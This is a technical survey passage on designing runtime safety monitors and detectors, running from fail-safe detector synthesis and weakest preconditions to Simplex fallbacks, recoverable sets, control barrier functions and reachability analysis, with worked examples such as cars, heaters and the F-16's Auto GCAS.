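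A monitor may be unable to enforce a predicate simply because it has too little memory. Suppose a shop sells two products and may not refund more units of either than it has sold. After at most 1,000 sales, there are 501,501 possible pairs of sales figures. The monitor has to distinguish all of them, because for any two pairs, some series of refunds is acceptable after one and not after the other. A single counter that changes by at most one per sale can take only 1,001 values, so the monitor would also need at least 501 control states. The number of states needed grows with the number of sales, so a monitor with a fixed number of states needs a second counter. By the same reasoning, each additional product requires another counter. This is consistent with the fact that two-counter machines can simulate any Turing machine, because those machines may take an enormous number of steps between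 events, whereas this monitor can change each counter by at most one per sale.

Saraç (2025), in *A Monitoring-Oriented Theory and Classification of Quantitative Specifications*, studies monitors that estimate a number, such as a server's average response time, and may give approximate answers. A designer can compare these monitors by their precision and the resources they use. For some properties, adding registers or states gives strictly better approximations. For others, finitely many states are enough for any desired precision. Roughly, these are the properties whose final value can be determined to within any desired margin from a finite part of the run. One example is a wear score that adds 1/2 if a machine overheats in its first hour, 1/4 if it overheats in the second, 1/8 in the third, and so on. After ten hours the score can rise by at most 1/1,024, so a monitor that stops counting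 then is off by at most that amount.

A fail-safe monitor must err on the safe side. The shop's monitor could count, for each product, the units sold and not yet refunded, and cap this count at 1,000. It then needs only 1,001 values per product and never permits an excess refund. It may refuse a valid refund, but only if sales went uncounted at the cap, and it can refuse no more units than it failed to count. Since the monitor has finitely many states, an algorithm can also analyse its specification completely.

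### A procedure for the designer

A designer can ask the following questions about each requirement, in this order.

1. Is one run enough to establish a violation? If the answer depends on other possible runs, as with information flow, look for a stricter rule about single runs.
2. Does every violation become certain after finitely many steps? If not, set a limit or change the order of events. The payment rule becomes a safety property if the confirmation has to come before the payment.
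3. Can the monitor stop the event that completes the violation? It cannot stop clocks, wind or other people. If one of these can complete the violation, the predicate has to block an earlier action, as the car's stopping-distance condition does.
4. Is there an algorithm that answers yes or no for every input, and how long does it take in the slowest case? If there is none, or if it takes longer than the time between commands, use a stricter predicate that the monitor can evaluate in time.
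5. What does the monitor have to remember? Count the quantities that can grow without limit and vary independently. If they do not fit into memory, cap or round them so that every error is an unnecessary refusal, and estimate how often that will happen.
6. Can a tool analyse the specification in advance? If it has finitely many states, or counters that meet Ray's restrictions, an algorithm can determine whether the rule ever blocks anything. Otherwise, run a solver with a time limit, and also test the monitor on at least one run that it must block and one that it must allow.

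## Designing a detector without missed dangers or needless halts

A detector should stop every dangerous action without stopping harmless ones. According to Jhumka and colleagues, programmers who write detectors by hand tend to make them too strict, so the system may halt on valid inputs. Arora and Kulkarni proved that every action has a condition under which it is safe to run. Building on this, *An Approach to Synthesize Safe Systems* by Jhumka, Freiling and colleagues defines detectors that are neither too strict nor too lax and gives an algorithm for constructing them.

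### A program with two sensors

Their example is a program that reads two sensors and sends the sum of the readings to an actuator. It repeats four actions:

1. read x, which is normally between 5 and 10;
2. read y, which is normally between 5 and 15;
3. set z := x + y;
4. output z.

Safety requires the output to stay between 10 and 25. Without faults it always does, because the smallest normal readings add up to 10 and the largest to 25.

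Each step of the program is a guarded action, written g → s. The program may execute the statement s only in states where the guard g is true. A counter c keeps the actions in order, so the step that adds x and y is "c = 3 → z := x + y; c := 4". Adding a detector d to an action changes its guard from g to "g and d".

A fault model describes what can go wrong as a set of extra actions that the program does not control. In the example, faults can at any time change x to any whole number from 0 to 25 and y to any whole number from 0 to 50. Suppose the program reads x = 10, a fault changes x to 25, and the program then reads y = 5. The addition sets z to 30.

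This last step is a bad transition, meaning that every run containing it violates the requirement. The addition is a critical action because faults can bring the program to a state where the addition causes a bad transition. Reading y = 5 after the fault did not itself break the requirement, but it led towards the violation. Jhumka and colleagues call a program step inconsistent if, in some run with faults, it belongs to an unbroken series of program steps that ends in a bad transition. In this run, the reading of y and the addition are inconsistent, but the reading of x is not, because the fault came after it.

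### Complete, accurate and perfect detectors

A detector is complete if it is false at the start of every inconsistent step of its action. It is accurate if it is false only at the start of inconsistent steps, and perfect if it is both complete and accurate.

For the addition, the condition 10 ≤ x + y ≤ 25 is a perfect detector. In the faulty run x + y is 30, so the program halts before the addition. The condition is always true for normal readings, but it is also true for some corrupted ones. If the sensors read 5 and 5 and a fault changes x to 20, the program outputs 25 instead of 10. This output is wrong but within the limits, which is all that fail-safe tolerance requires.

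Putting complete detectors on all critical actions keeps the program safe under faults. If the specification is fusion closed (after adding history variables if needed), any run that violates it must contain a bad transition. By assumption, faults cannot take bad transitions, so only a critical action could take one. But a bad transition is an inconsistent step, so the action's complete detector would be false and the action could not run.

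An accurate detector leaves the program's behaviour unchanged when there are no faults. The theory assumes that the original program is correct in the absence of faults, so a fault-free run cannot contain an inconsistent step, from which the program could reach a violation by its own steps. An accurate detector therefore never blocks a step in a fault-free run. It also cannot create new runs, since it only adds a condition to an action.

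Only the accuracy argument assumes that the original program is correct. To apply the theory to an untrusted controller, a designer can let the fault model set the controller's command to any value. Complete detectors still ensure safety, but they may intervene even when all the hardware works, because the controller may issue unsafe commands.

### Faults that no detector can stop

The safety argument fails if a fault can violate the requirement directly. For example, if interference on the wire to the actuator can turn a 15 into a 30, there is no program action for the detector to guard. Jhumka and colleagues therefore exclude such faults from the fault model and recommend redundancy at another level to make them unlikely.

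Where the designer puts the check can determine whether a fault violates safety directly. In the two-sensor program, a fault might change z from 15 to 30 after the addition but before the output. The guard on the addition cannot catch this, but the guard 10 ≤ z ≤ 25 on the output action can. It is therefore best to check a value at the last action before it leaves the program.

The theory also treats the check and the action as a single step. Arora and Kulkarni show how to separate them in a program that reads a value from a memory address that may be missing. One action sets a flag if the address is present, and another reads the value only if the flag is set. This is safe in their example because the fault can remove the address only at the start. If the fault could also remove the address after the program set the flag, the program might read an arbitrary value.

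The environment can cause a violation too. Roohitavaf and Kulkarni (2015), in *Stabilization and Fault-Tolerance in Presence of Unchangeable Environment Actions*, use the example of a pressure cooker on a heat source that is always on. A vent lowers the pressure when it reaches 4 or 5, but the vent can fail. At 6, a valve opens and brings the pressure below 4. Suppose that a rise from 6 to 7 would burst the cooker. No guard can block this rise, because the heat source causes it, and a controller that halted would leave the heat on. The valve has to open before the next rise, so the model assumes that the program gets at least one step between any two steps of the environment. (The same reasoning leads to recoverable sets for vehicles, which also keep moving when their controller halts.)

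### Halting earlier

The guard on the addition stops the program at the last possible moment. In *On Systematic Design of Fast and Perfect Detectors*, Jhumka, Gärtner and colleagues (2002) instead remove the first inconsistent step after a fault. In the two-sensor program, this means halting as soon as x is 25, before reading y. Halting early keeps the error from spreading to other processes, so a local repair may be enough.

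However, an early check often has less information. If a fault sets x to 18, the output will be 23 if y is then read as 5, but 28 if y is read as 10. A guard on the step that reads y is evaluated before y is known. If the guard lets the program continue, it is not complete, because y may be 10. If it halts the program, it is not accurate, because y may be 5. The 2002 algorithm can remove the step in which y becomes 10 and keep the one in which y becomes 5, but a real program cannot control what its sensor reads.

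A complete early guard must allow for every normal value of y. It therefore requires both x + 5 ≥ 10 and x + 15 ≤ 25, so 5 ≤ x ≤ 10. This guard never stops a fault-free run, but it does stop some faulty runs that would have stayed within the limits. The program still needs the guard on the addition, because a fault can occur after the early check.

### Constructing detectors by enumeration

For programs whose variables have finite domains, Jhumka and colleagues construct perfect detectors automatically. The algorithm takes the program's transitions, the fault transitions and a list of bad transitions, and works as follows:

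1. Follow program and fault transitions from the initial states to find every transition that can occur.
2. Among these, collect the inconsistent transitions of critical actions.
3. Delete them from the program.

In the two-sensor program, x can take 26 values and y can take 51, so the addition can start from 1,326 pairs. The sum is between 10 and 25 for 296 of them. The algorithm deletes the transitions that start from the other 1,030 and outputs a list of the remaining transitions. Someone has to work out by hand that this list corresponds to the formula 10 ≤ x + y ≤ 25.

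The running time is polynomial in the number of states, but that number grows exponentially with the number of variables. Gärtner and Jhumka point out that adding history variables also makes the number of states grow exponentially. In *DiConic Addition of Failsafe Fault-Tolerance* (2007), Ebnenasir revises each action separately so that many machines can share the work.

The problem becomes harder in a distributed program, where a process may be unable to read all the variables. Suppose an action that changes a from 0 to 1 is dangerous only when b = 1, but the process cannot read b. Its guard must then block the action in both cases, including the harmless one where b = 0. Kulkarni and Ebnenasir prove in *The Complexity of Adding Failsafe Fault-Tolerance* that adding fail-safe tolerance to distributed programs is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. An earlier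 conjecture was that it would be easy. They also identify a restricted class, which includes distributed consensus, for which it can be done in polynomial time.

The algorithm also depends on a correct list of bad transitions, and the list in the case study by Jhumka and colleagues contains a mistake. In the case study, several processes in a ring share a resource that only one may use at a time. Each process has a variable that is 0 or 1. Process 0 may use the resource if its variable equals that of the last process, and then flips its own variable. Any other process may use the resource if its variable differs from its predecessor's, and then copies the predecessor's value. A fault can replace a variable with an error mark. The list of bad transitions contains every action by a process whose predecessor has the error mark, and the algorithm adds guards that block these actions.

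Two processes can still act at the same time with these guards, although the paper concludes that they cannot. Suppose there are three processes and a fault has hit the middle one, so that the variables are 0, error, 0. Process 0 can act because its variable equals that of process 2, and process 1 can act because its variable differs from its predecessor's, which is intact. The guards block everything on the list, but the list omits this case. Requiring each process to also check that its own variable is intact fixes the problem.

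### Infinite domains and weakest preconditions

If x and y can be any whole numbers, the algorithm never finishes listing the transitions. A perfect detector for the addition still exists, because the proof does not depend on the number of states. For each action, Arora and Kulkarni take the set of all states from which executing it keeps the run acceptable. This set, which can be infinite, is the weakest safe predicate, meaning the one that permits the action in the most states.

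In *Understanding Safety Constraints Coalgebraically*, Zholtkevych and Labzhaniia (2020) extend this kind of argument to sequences of events. They describe a universal detector whose state is the set of all event sequences that would complete a violation from now. When an event arrives, the detector raises an alarm if the set contains the sequence made up of just that event. Otherwise it keeps only the sequences that begin with the event and removes the event from the front of each. Any other detector for the same events behaves like this one from a suitable starting state.

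The set may be infinite, so a real monitor needs a short description of it. For example, if the third failed login is a violation, the set contains infinitely many sequences, because any number of successful logins can occur between the failures. The monitor can describe the set with one number, the count of failures still allowed.

For a single action, the short description is often easy to calculate. Dijkstra introduced the weakest precondition of a statement, which is the set of all starting states from which the statement finishes in a state that meets a given requirement. For an assignment, such as the drone's climb command, the designer finds it by substitution. Replacing z with x + y in 10 ≤ z ≤ 25 gives 10 ≤ x + y ≤ 25, which is correct for all whole numbers. The designer need not determine which states the program can reach, since blocking an action in a state that never occurs has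 no effect.

The guard has to use the same arithmetic as the assignment. If the guard adds in 8 bits, 200 + 70 wraps around to 14 and passes the check, but an assignment that adds in 16 bits sets z to 270.

Similar rules apply to longer pieces of code. For two statements in a row, the designer works backwards from the second to the first. For "if b then S, else T", the precondition is that either b is true and S is safe, or b is false and T is safe. The formula can double in size with each successive branch, but it stays finite.

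Loops are harder because the number of repetitions may have no limit. Suppose a heater runs in cycles that nothing can interrupt. A cycle starts at power n, a whole number, and the power drops by one every minute until it reaches zero. Each minute adds as many units of heat to a tank as the current power, and the tank must never hold more than 100 units. If it holds s units at the start, substitution gives a separate condition for each n:

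- s ≤ 100 for n = 0;
- s + 1 ≤ 100 for n = 1;
- s + 3 ≤ 100 for n = 2, and so on without end.

Here a designer can replace the list with a single formula, s + n(n + 1)/2 ≤ 100. No algorithm can find the exact precondition of every loop, because such an algorithm could solve the halting problem. The designer can often avoid this difficulty by placing the guard after the loop. This works if the loop only computes a value, but not for the heater, where the loop itself does the damage.

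### Approximating the safe set from inside

When the weakest precondition is unknown or too complicated, the designer can use a subset of the states that satisfy it. Arora and Kulkarni note that any condition stronger than a safe one is also safe. The detector remains complete but loses some accuracy.

Suppose the heater's designer wants a guard made only of linear inequalities, which are easier for a solver to handle. No safe cycle starts with n above 13, because even n = 14 would add 105 units. For n up to 13, (n + 1)/2 is at most 7, so a cycle adds at most 7n units. The guard "n ≤ 13 and s + 7n ≤ 100" is therefore complete.

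It also refuses some safe cycles. With s = 70 and n = 6, the guard allows for 42 units of heat and blocks the cycle, although the tank would end up with only 91. If s takes whole values from 0 upwards, there are 959 safe combinations of s and n, and the guard refuses 182 of them, or 19 percent. Using two linear conditions reduces the loss:

| Starting power | Guard | Safe combinations refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
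| n from 0 to 6 | s + 3.5n ≤ 100 | 19 |
| n from 7 to 13 | s + 10n − 39 ≤ 100 | 28 |

Together they reject 47 combinations, about 5 percent. An approximation that includes states outside the safe set would be dangerous. For example, s + 3n ≤ 100 permits a cycle with s = 50 and n = 13, which would leave 141 units in the tank.

How much the lost accuracy matters depends on which states occur in normal operation. If normal cycles always start with s at most 50 and n at most 7, even the simpler guard never blocks one, because 50 + 49 is 99. The designer can use a solver to search for normal states that fail the guard, as well as for violations that the guard permits. If the exact set of normal states is unknown, the solver can search a larger set that contains it. Any counterexample may then be a state that never occurs, but if the solver finds none, the guard causes no needless halts in normal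 operation.

Jhumka and colleagues apply the same one-sided reasoning to security. Their example is a Unix process that must give up its special privileges before it starts another program. No algorithm can determine exactly which sequences of operations an arbitrary program can produce, so they analyse a simpler model that produces every real sequence and possibly some impossible ones. Because the model includes every real sequence, the analysis cannot miss a real danger, though it can report one that does not exist.

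In the example, the function that should drop the privileges returns early if it cannot find the user's record. The detector uses a variable that starts as "privileged" and changes to "unprivileged" after the system call that drops the privileges. If the variable is still "privileged" when the process is about to start the other program, the process exits. But the published code changes the variable without checking whether the system call succeeded, so if the call failed, the detector would let a privileged process continue. To avoid missing this danger, the code should change the variable only after confirming that the privileges are gone.

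## Choosing the fallback and the moment to hand over

A vehicle keeps moving when its controller halts, so its monitor needs a fallback that can take control, and must hand over while the fallback can still succeed. The usual design is Simplex, from control engineering, which pairs a complex controller with a simple, verified one. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) still choose it for vehicles and robots that use large language models in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*.

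### One cycle of Simplex

Simplex adds a decision module, which switches between the untrusted controller and the fallback. As *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes it, engineers certify the fallback and the decision module in advance, but not the controller. The system repeats these steps many times a second:

1. The decision module reads the current state from the sensors.
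2. The controller proposes a command, and the fallback computes its own.
3. The decision module predicts the state one cycle ahead if the controller's command takes effect.
4. If the fallback could keep the system safe from that predicted state, the controller's command goes through. Otherwise the fallback's command does.
5. While the fallback is in charge, the decision module also determines when to hand control back.

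*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) shows why this works. Suppose the fallback can keep the system safe from the current state. The controller's command passes the test only if the fallback can also keep the system safe from the next state. If the command fails, the fallback acts, and by assumption it can keep the system safe. The proof doesn't depend on how the controller chooses its commands, so engineers can retrain or replace the controller without repeating the proof.

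The argument requires the decision module and the fallback to run in every cycle. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the controller. If an operating system fault crashes the fallback, the guarantee no longer holds.

### Fallbacks for vehicles that cannot stop

A ground vehicle can usually brake to a standstill and remain there, but a fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest a motion it can repeat, such as circling at a safe height. A spacecraft near another one can enter an orbit around it that needs no thrust. The designer has to show that the fallback steers the vehicle back to its circle or orbit from some distance away, because the slightest disturbance moves it off the exact path. An aircraft also runs out of fuel eventually, so circling only gives time to arrange a landing.

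The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on F-16 fighters has a single fallback: roll the wings level and pull up at 5 g. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and his aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground. A fixed manoeuvre is easier to verify than one the computer optimises in flight, and pilots trusted this one partly because it resembled their training.

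Even a good fallback can be dangerous at the wrong time. Auto GCAS must not pull up during landing or aerial refuelling, or when a subsystem it relies on has failed. Its developers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. This order makes sense because pilots can switch the system off, and one pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead them to do so.

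The developers therefore measured how late pilots would pull up themselves. Pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on these tests, an automatic recovery does not count as a nuisance if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment, when a recovery would leave the aircraft just scraping the ground. When several manoeuvres are possible, a popular rule is to wait until only one would still work and then fly it.

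### Safe, recoverable and trigger sets

The safe set contains every state that satisfies the safety requirement now. (Hobbs and colleagues call this the constraint set and use "safe set" for a smaller one.) The recoverable set contains the safe states from which the fallback can keep the system safe from then on. The trigger set, despite its name, contains the recoverable states in which the monitor leaves the controller in charge.

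Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, studies monitors for learned controllers in mobile phone networks and calls it a common error to confuse the safe set with the recoverable set. A monitor that trips at the edge of the safe set can be too late, as a one-variable example shows. Let x measure how far a machine is from balance, and let x' be its value one step later:

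x' = 1.2x + u

The imbalance grows by 20 percent per step unless the command u counteracts it. Safety requires x to stay between −8 and 8. The fallback can push with a strength of up to 1 in either direction, and the controller with up to 0.5.

At x = 6 the system is safe, but the fallback can no longer keep it safe. Its strongest command gives 1.2 × 6 − 1 = 6.2, and the next values are 6.44, 6.73, 7.07, 7.49, 7.99 and 8.58. The fallback can reduce x only if 1.2x − 1 < x, which means x < 5. At x = 5 it can hold x constant, and above 5 x grows at every step even under the strongest command. The recoverable set therefore runs from −5 to 5.

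Suppose the monitor reads x once per step and does not examine the command. If it leaves the controller in charge, x may grow to 1.2x + 0.5 before the next reading. That value must not exceed 5, so the monitor can leave the controller in charge only when x is at most 3.75. If it waited until x = 4 to hand over, x could reach 5.3 one step later. Even with the fallback pushing at full strength from then on, x would pass 8 after thirteen more steps.

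The trigger set depends on what the monitor knows and how fast it reacts:

- If the monitor tests the proposed command, it can allow any u for which 1.2x + u stays between −5 and 5. At x = 4 it would allow a push of 0.2 but not 0.5.
- If the switch to the fallback takes one extra step, the controller can push twice, and the limit drops from 3.75 to 2.7.
- If the sensor can be off by 0.2, the monitor has to trip at a reading of 3.55.

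*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the common shortcut of shrinking the recoverable set by the fastest possible change in one step. Here x can grow by at most 0.2 × 5 + 0.5 = 1.5 per step, so the shortcut gives 3.5, which is safe but slightly stricter than necessary. *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (2026) uses a margin in time and calls the fallback when at most one sampling interval is left. The proof assumes an instantaneous switch, and engineers have to verify beforehand that the fallback works from every state in which the monitor may call it.

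A stronger fallback enlarges the recoverable set. With a strength of 1.6, it could hold the machine even at x = 8, so the recoverable set would equal the safe set. Al-Eryani requires the fallback to be stronger than the controller, arguing that it could not otherwise undo what the controller did. Safety does not require this in our example. A fallback with a strength of only 0.5 could recover from up to x = 2.5, and the monitor would have to trip at 1.67. The system would stay safe, but the controller would have less than half as much room.

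### How much gap a car needs

The same reasoning gives a braking rule for a car approaching a stationary obstacle. Let v be the car's speed, b its braking deceleration, A the strongest acceleration the controller can command, and T the time between checks. The monitor reads the speed and the distance to the obstacle but not the command, so it has to allow for full acceleration until the next check.

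During this time the car covers vT + AT²/2 metres and reaches a speed of v + AT. The fallback then brakes. Stopping from a speed w takes w/b seconds at an average speed of w/2, which makes w²/(2b) metres. The gap at the first check must therefore be at least

vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2b).

If the gap is smaller, the monitor brakes at once. For a car at 20 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s² and accelerate at 2 m/s², the parts add up as follows:

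| Time between checks | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Needed gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 s | 2.01 m | 40.80 m | 42.8 m |
| 0.5 s | 10.25 m | 44.10 m | 54.4 m |

An ideal monitor that reacted instantly would need 40 m. Checking every half second instead of every tenth of a second adds 11.5 m to the distance needed. A delay in the brakes has the same effect as a longer T. If the brakes take another 0.2 s to engage and the car may accelerate until then, the monitor that runs every 0.1 s needs 48.5 m. Theorem provers can verify rules of this kind, and a separate check at run time can test whether the car moves as the model assumes.

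A few lines of algebra give the recoverable set for the car and the one-variable machine. Most systems have too many interacting variables for this, so engineers use one of three methods instead.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function h is positive inside the set the designer wants the system to stay in, zero on its edge and negative outside. The monitor allows h to decrease, but more slowly the closer it is to zero:

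rate of change of h ≥ −γh

The positive constant γ sets how quickly the system may approach the edge. If the condition holds at all times, h shrinks at most exponentially, so it never becomes negative. (Hobbs and colleagues allow any increasing function of h that is zero at h = 0 in place of γh.)

For the car with 5 m/s² brakes, a suitable function is h = 10d − v², where d is the gap. It is at least zero exactly when the car can still stop. The gap shrinks at the rate v, and the speed changes at the commanded acceleration a, so h changes at the rate −10v − 2va. Putting this into the condition and solving for a gives

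a ≤ γ(10d − v²)/(2v) − 5.

The filtering problem is to find the command that satisfies the condition and is closest to the controller's. For a single acceleration, the monitor caps the command at the limit. With several commands, such as braking and steering, it minimises the squared difference from the controller's proposal. If the commands enter the equations of motion linearly, this is a quadratic program, which standard solvers handle quickly.

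At 20 m/s, the car may accelerate by at most the following amounts, where 2 m/s² means no restriction:

| Gap | Limit with γ = 1 | Limit with γ = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 68 m | 2 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
| 60 m | 0 | 2 m/s² |
| 50 m | −2.5 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
| 45 m | −3.75 m/s² | 1.25 m/s² |
| 40 m | −5 m/s² | −5 m/s² |

With γ = 1, the filter starts to intervene at 68 m and brakes gradually. A larger γ makes the filter intervene later and brake more abruptly. It can also make the filter unsafe, because the condition must be met at every instant, but a computer keeps each command fixed for a whole cycle. With γ = 20 and a cycle of 0.1 s, the filter would permit full acceleration at a gap of 42.5 m. A cycle later, the car would be 40.5 m from the obstacle and would need 40.8 m to stop.

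Finding h is the hard part. Its rate of change has to depend on the command, so h can't be the gap d alone, because acceleration affects the gap only by first changing the speed. Every state in the set must also have a permitted command. If the designer uses h = 16d − v², assuming the brakes can manage 8 m/s², the filter will require 8 m/s² near the edge of the set, and a car that can brake at only 5 m/s² will have no permitted command there.

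Engineers can derive a barrier function from a Lyapunov function, an energy-like measure that a stabilising fallback always reduces. Under this fallback, the system can never leave the region where the measure is below a fixed level. For systems with polynomial equations, sum-of-squares optimisation can search for such functions automatically, but it requires a moderate to high amount of computation. Engineers can also train a neural network to serve as the function.

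The resulting regions are often too small. Hobbs and colleagues consider a weight on a spring whose position and velocity must both stay between −1 and 1, so the allowed states form a square. Their Lyapunov function gives an ellipse that covers 69 percent of the square. Some states outside the ellipse are also recoverable, because the fallback brings the system from them into the ellipse without leaving the square.

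### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes the largest recoverable set any fallback could achieve. It starts with a margin l(x), which is positive for safe states and negative for unsafe ones. The value function V(x) is the smallest margin the system will ever have if it starts at x, under the best possible control and the worst possible disturbances. A state is recoverable exactly when V(x) is at least zero.

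For the car, l is the gap d to the obstacle. The best control is full braking, so V = d − v²/10, the gap that remains once the car has stopped. At 20 m/s and 50 m from the obstacle, V is 10 m.

In general, a computer finds V by working backwards on a grid of states. It begins with V₀ = l, which covers only the present moment. In each round it extends the calculation by one step:

Vₖ₊₁(x) = the smaller of l(x) and the best Vₖ(next state) that the control can guarantee against every disturbance.

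The rounds continue until the values stop changing. In continuous time, V solves a partial differential equation called the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation. For the machine with x' = 1.2x + u and a fallback of strength 1, the first round finds that states up to 7.5 are safe for one step. States up to 6.2 are safe for five steps, up to 5.48 for ten and up to 5.08 for twenty. The true limit is 5, so stopping the calculation early gives a set that is too large and includes unsafe states.

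The grid limits the method to systems with few variables. With 100 points per variable, the grid has 10⁴ points for two variables and 10¹² for six. At eight bytes per value, the six-variable grid takes 8 terabytes, and each round has to update every point. At run time the monitor only looks up a value, which is fast if the table fits in memory.

Rounding to the points of a coarse table reduces accuracy. If the points for the car are 1 m and 0.3 m/s apart and the monitor always uses the least favourable corner of the cell, it may intervene up to 2.2 m earlier than necessary at 20 m/s. Interpolating between the corners is more accurate but requires a proven bound on the error.

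The result also assumes that the fallback applies the best possible control, so a designer who installs a simpler fallback has to compute the set for that fallback. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026), these methods map the exact shape of the boundary and are much less conservative than energy-based certificates.

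### Simulating the fallback during operation

The monitor can also check only whether the state it is about to enter is recoverable, which avoids computing the whole recoverable set. In the version by Hobbs and colleagues, the monitor predicts the state after the controller's command and simulates the fallback from there. It allows the command if every simulated state is safe and the last one lies in a small set where the fallback can keep the system indefinitely, such as a standstill or a circle in the air. The designer has to find only this small set in advance. If an obstacle appears, the next simulation can include it without new offline work.

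A single simulated path does not prove that the fallback is safe. The simulation computes the state only at separate points, and a drone at 20 m/s moves 2 m between points a tenth of a second apart, so the simulation can miss a wire between them. The measured state and the model are also slightly wrong, and the errors can grow. In the one-variable machine, with the fallback pushing at full strength, an initial error of 0.1 grows to 0.62 in ten steps.

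To account for this, the monitor can calculate a reachable set, which contains every state the system might be in at each step, and check all of it. Computers usually enclose such sets in simple shapes, which adds states the system can't reach. If a square turns by 45 degrees, the smallest upright square around it is 1.41 times as wide. After eight turns, with a new upright square drawn around the last one each time, the square is 16 times as wide, although the actual set has not grown. Engineers call this the wrapping effect. Taylor models reduce it by describing the set with a polynomial plus a small error interval, but they take longer to compute.

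Bak, Johnson and colleagues (2015), in *Real-time reachability for verified simplex design*, want the switching logic to guarantee safety while using the complex, untrusted controller as much as possible. They combine a Lyapunov region with reachability analysis at runtime, which greatly enlarges the region in which that controller can act, according to *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021).

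The calculation must also finish before the next command is due. Lübke and Schupp (2021) note in *WCET-aware reachability for verified simplex design* that earlier online algorithms became more precise the longer they ran, whereas many safety-critical systems need a fixed limit on running time.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) describes a design that doesn't require the fallback to be verified in advance. The monitor always stores a sequence of commands that it has already proved will keep the system permanently safe from the current state. It accepts a new command only together with a new sequence that passes the same proof. If the proof fails or takes too long, the system continues with the stored sequence. The safety theorem therefore holds whatever the controller and the fallback produce. However, the system needs one safe sequence at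 the start, and the proofs depend on the model of the system.

### What the three methods cost

| | Barrier function | Hamilton–Jacobi grid | Online simulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Work in advance | Find a formula and prove it | Compute a value for every grid point | Find a fallback and a small set it can hold |
| Work per cycle | Solve a small optimisation problem | Look up a value | Simulate the fallback and bound the errors |
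| Why it may intervene too early | The formula's set is too small, or γ is low | Rounding between grid points | The error bounds grow |
| Typical obstacle | No permitted command exists | Too many variables | No answer in time |

Hobbs and colleagues compared four monitors on a simulated vehicle that accelerates towards a wall and receives ten commands a second. Two monitors switched to full braking, and two used barrier conditions. In each pair, one had an explicit formula for the recoverable set and the other simulated the fallback. The two switching monitors behaved almost identically, and the barrier monitors intervened slightly earlier. The example involved only a position and a speed, so it was too simple to show differences in how much computation the monitors needed.

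Jäger and colleagues do the computationally demanding reachability calculations at design time. They compute recoverable sets for separate ranges of operating conditions, and the monitor selects and combines those that fit the current situation. They tested the monitor in simulation and on hardware, using a wheeled path-following robot driven by a neural network trained through imitation learning. The decision module took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at worst, less than a tenth of the control period. A designer has to plan for the worst case, which was almost 150 times the average.

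In another experiment, the results depended heavily on the predicate the monitor checked. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) gave simulated cars faulty instructions, such as to skip a required checkpoint or enter a restricted area. A Simplex monitor that checked only driving safety intervened an average of 1.4 times per run and took 12.2 ms per step. The cars completed 44 percent of their missions, the same as without a monitor. With a monitor that also predicted whether the mission was still possible, they completed 73 percent, with 5.4 interventions per run. This monitor took 0.08 ms per step, but the difference in time is little evidence about Simplex in general, because the two programs checked different things.

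### Handing control back

The simplest rule is to return control as soon as the controller's next command passes the test. This can cause rapid switching, or chatter. Suppose a drone may not fly above 200 m, the controller climbs 0.5 m per step, and the fallback descends 0.5 m per step. At 199.8 m the monitor blocks the climb and the drone descends to 199.3 m. The next climb passes and takes it back to 199.8 m. At ten steps a second, control changes hands ten times a second, which wears out actuators and makes the flight rough.

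If the monitor waits until the drone is at or below 195 m before releasing the fallback, control switches only once a second. Hobbs and colleagues call such a monitor latched, because the fallback stays in control until a separate release condition holds. Auto GCAS continues its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a course clear of the ground.

Near the edge of the recoverable set, an early release also gives the controller very little time in control. In the one-variable machine, a controller that keeps pushing outwards from x = 3.7 reaches 4.94 in one step. The fallback then needs 17 steps to bring x back below the trigger limit of 3.75, because it is barely stronger than the machine's drift. If the monitor waits until x is down to 1 before releasing control, the same controller gets 4 steps before the fallback takes over for 16.

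*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) bases the waiting time on dwell time, a concept from the theory of switched systems. Switching between two stable controllers at the wrong moments can make a system unstable. Suppose a switch can double an energy-like measure of the error, and each controller halves it every two seconds. The error then shrinks in the long run if the switches are more than two seconds apart on average. This calculation needs a stability guarantee for both controllers, and an untrusted controller has none. Waiting can ensure that the fallback has stabilised the system before the handover, but afterwards safety depends on the trigger again.

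Barrier filters change commands gradually, which Hobbs and colleagues say eliminates chatter, but Jäger and colleagues list chatter as a weakness of these filters. Both can be right, because the first claim is about an ideal model and the second is about small fluctuations in the state. With γ = 1, a 10 cm error in the measured gap changes the car's permitted acceleration by only 0.025 m/s² at 20 m/s, but by 0.5 m/s² at 1 m/s.

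Engineers can also blend the two commands, giving the fallback more weight as the system nears the edge of the safe region. But the average of two safe commands may be unsafe. If the controller steers left around a tree and the fallback steers right, an equal mixture sends the vehicle straight into the tree.

### Disturbances beyond the assumed bound

Each method can allow for disturbances if they have a known limit. Suppose an outside force can shift the one-variable machine's state by up to 0.2 in either direction at every step. The fallback's effective strength then falls from 1 to 0.8, the recoverable limit from 5 to 4, and the trigger limit from 3.75 to 2.75. A barrier filter's condition must hold under every possible disturbance. If the disturbance enters the equations linearly and its range is a box, checking the box's corners is enough.

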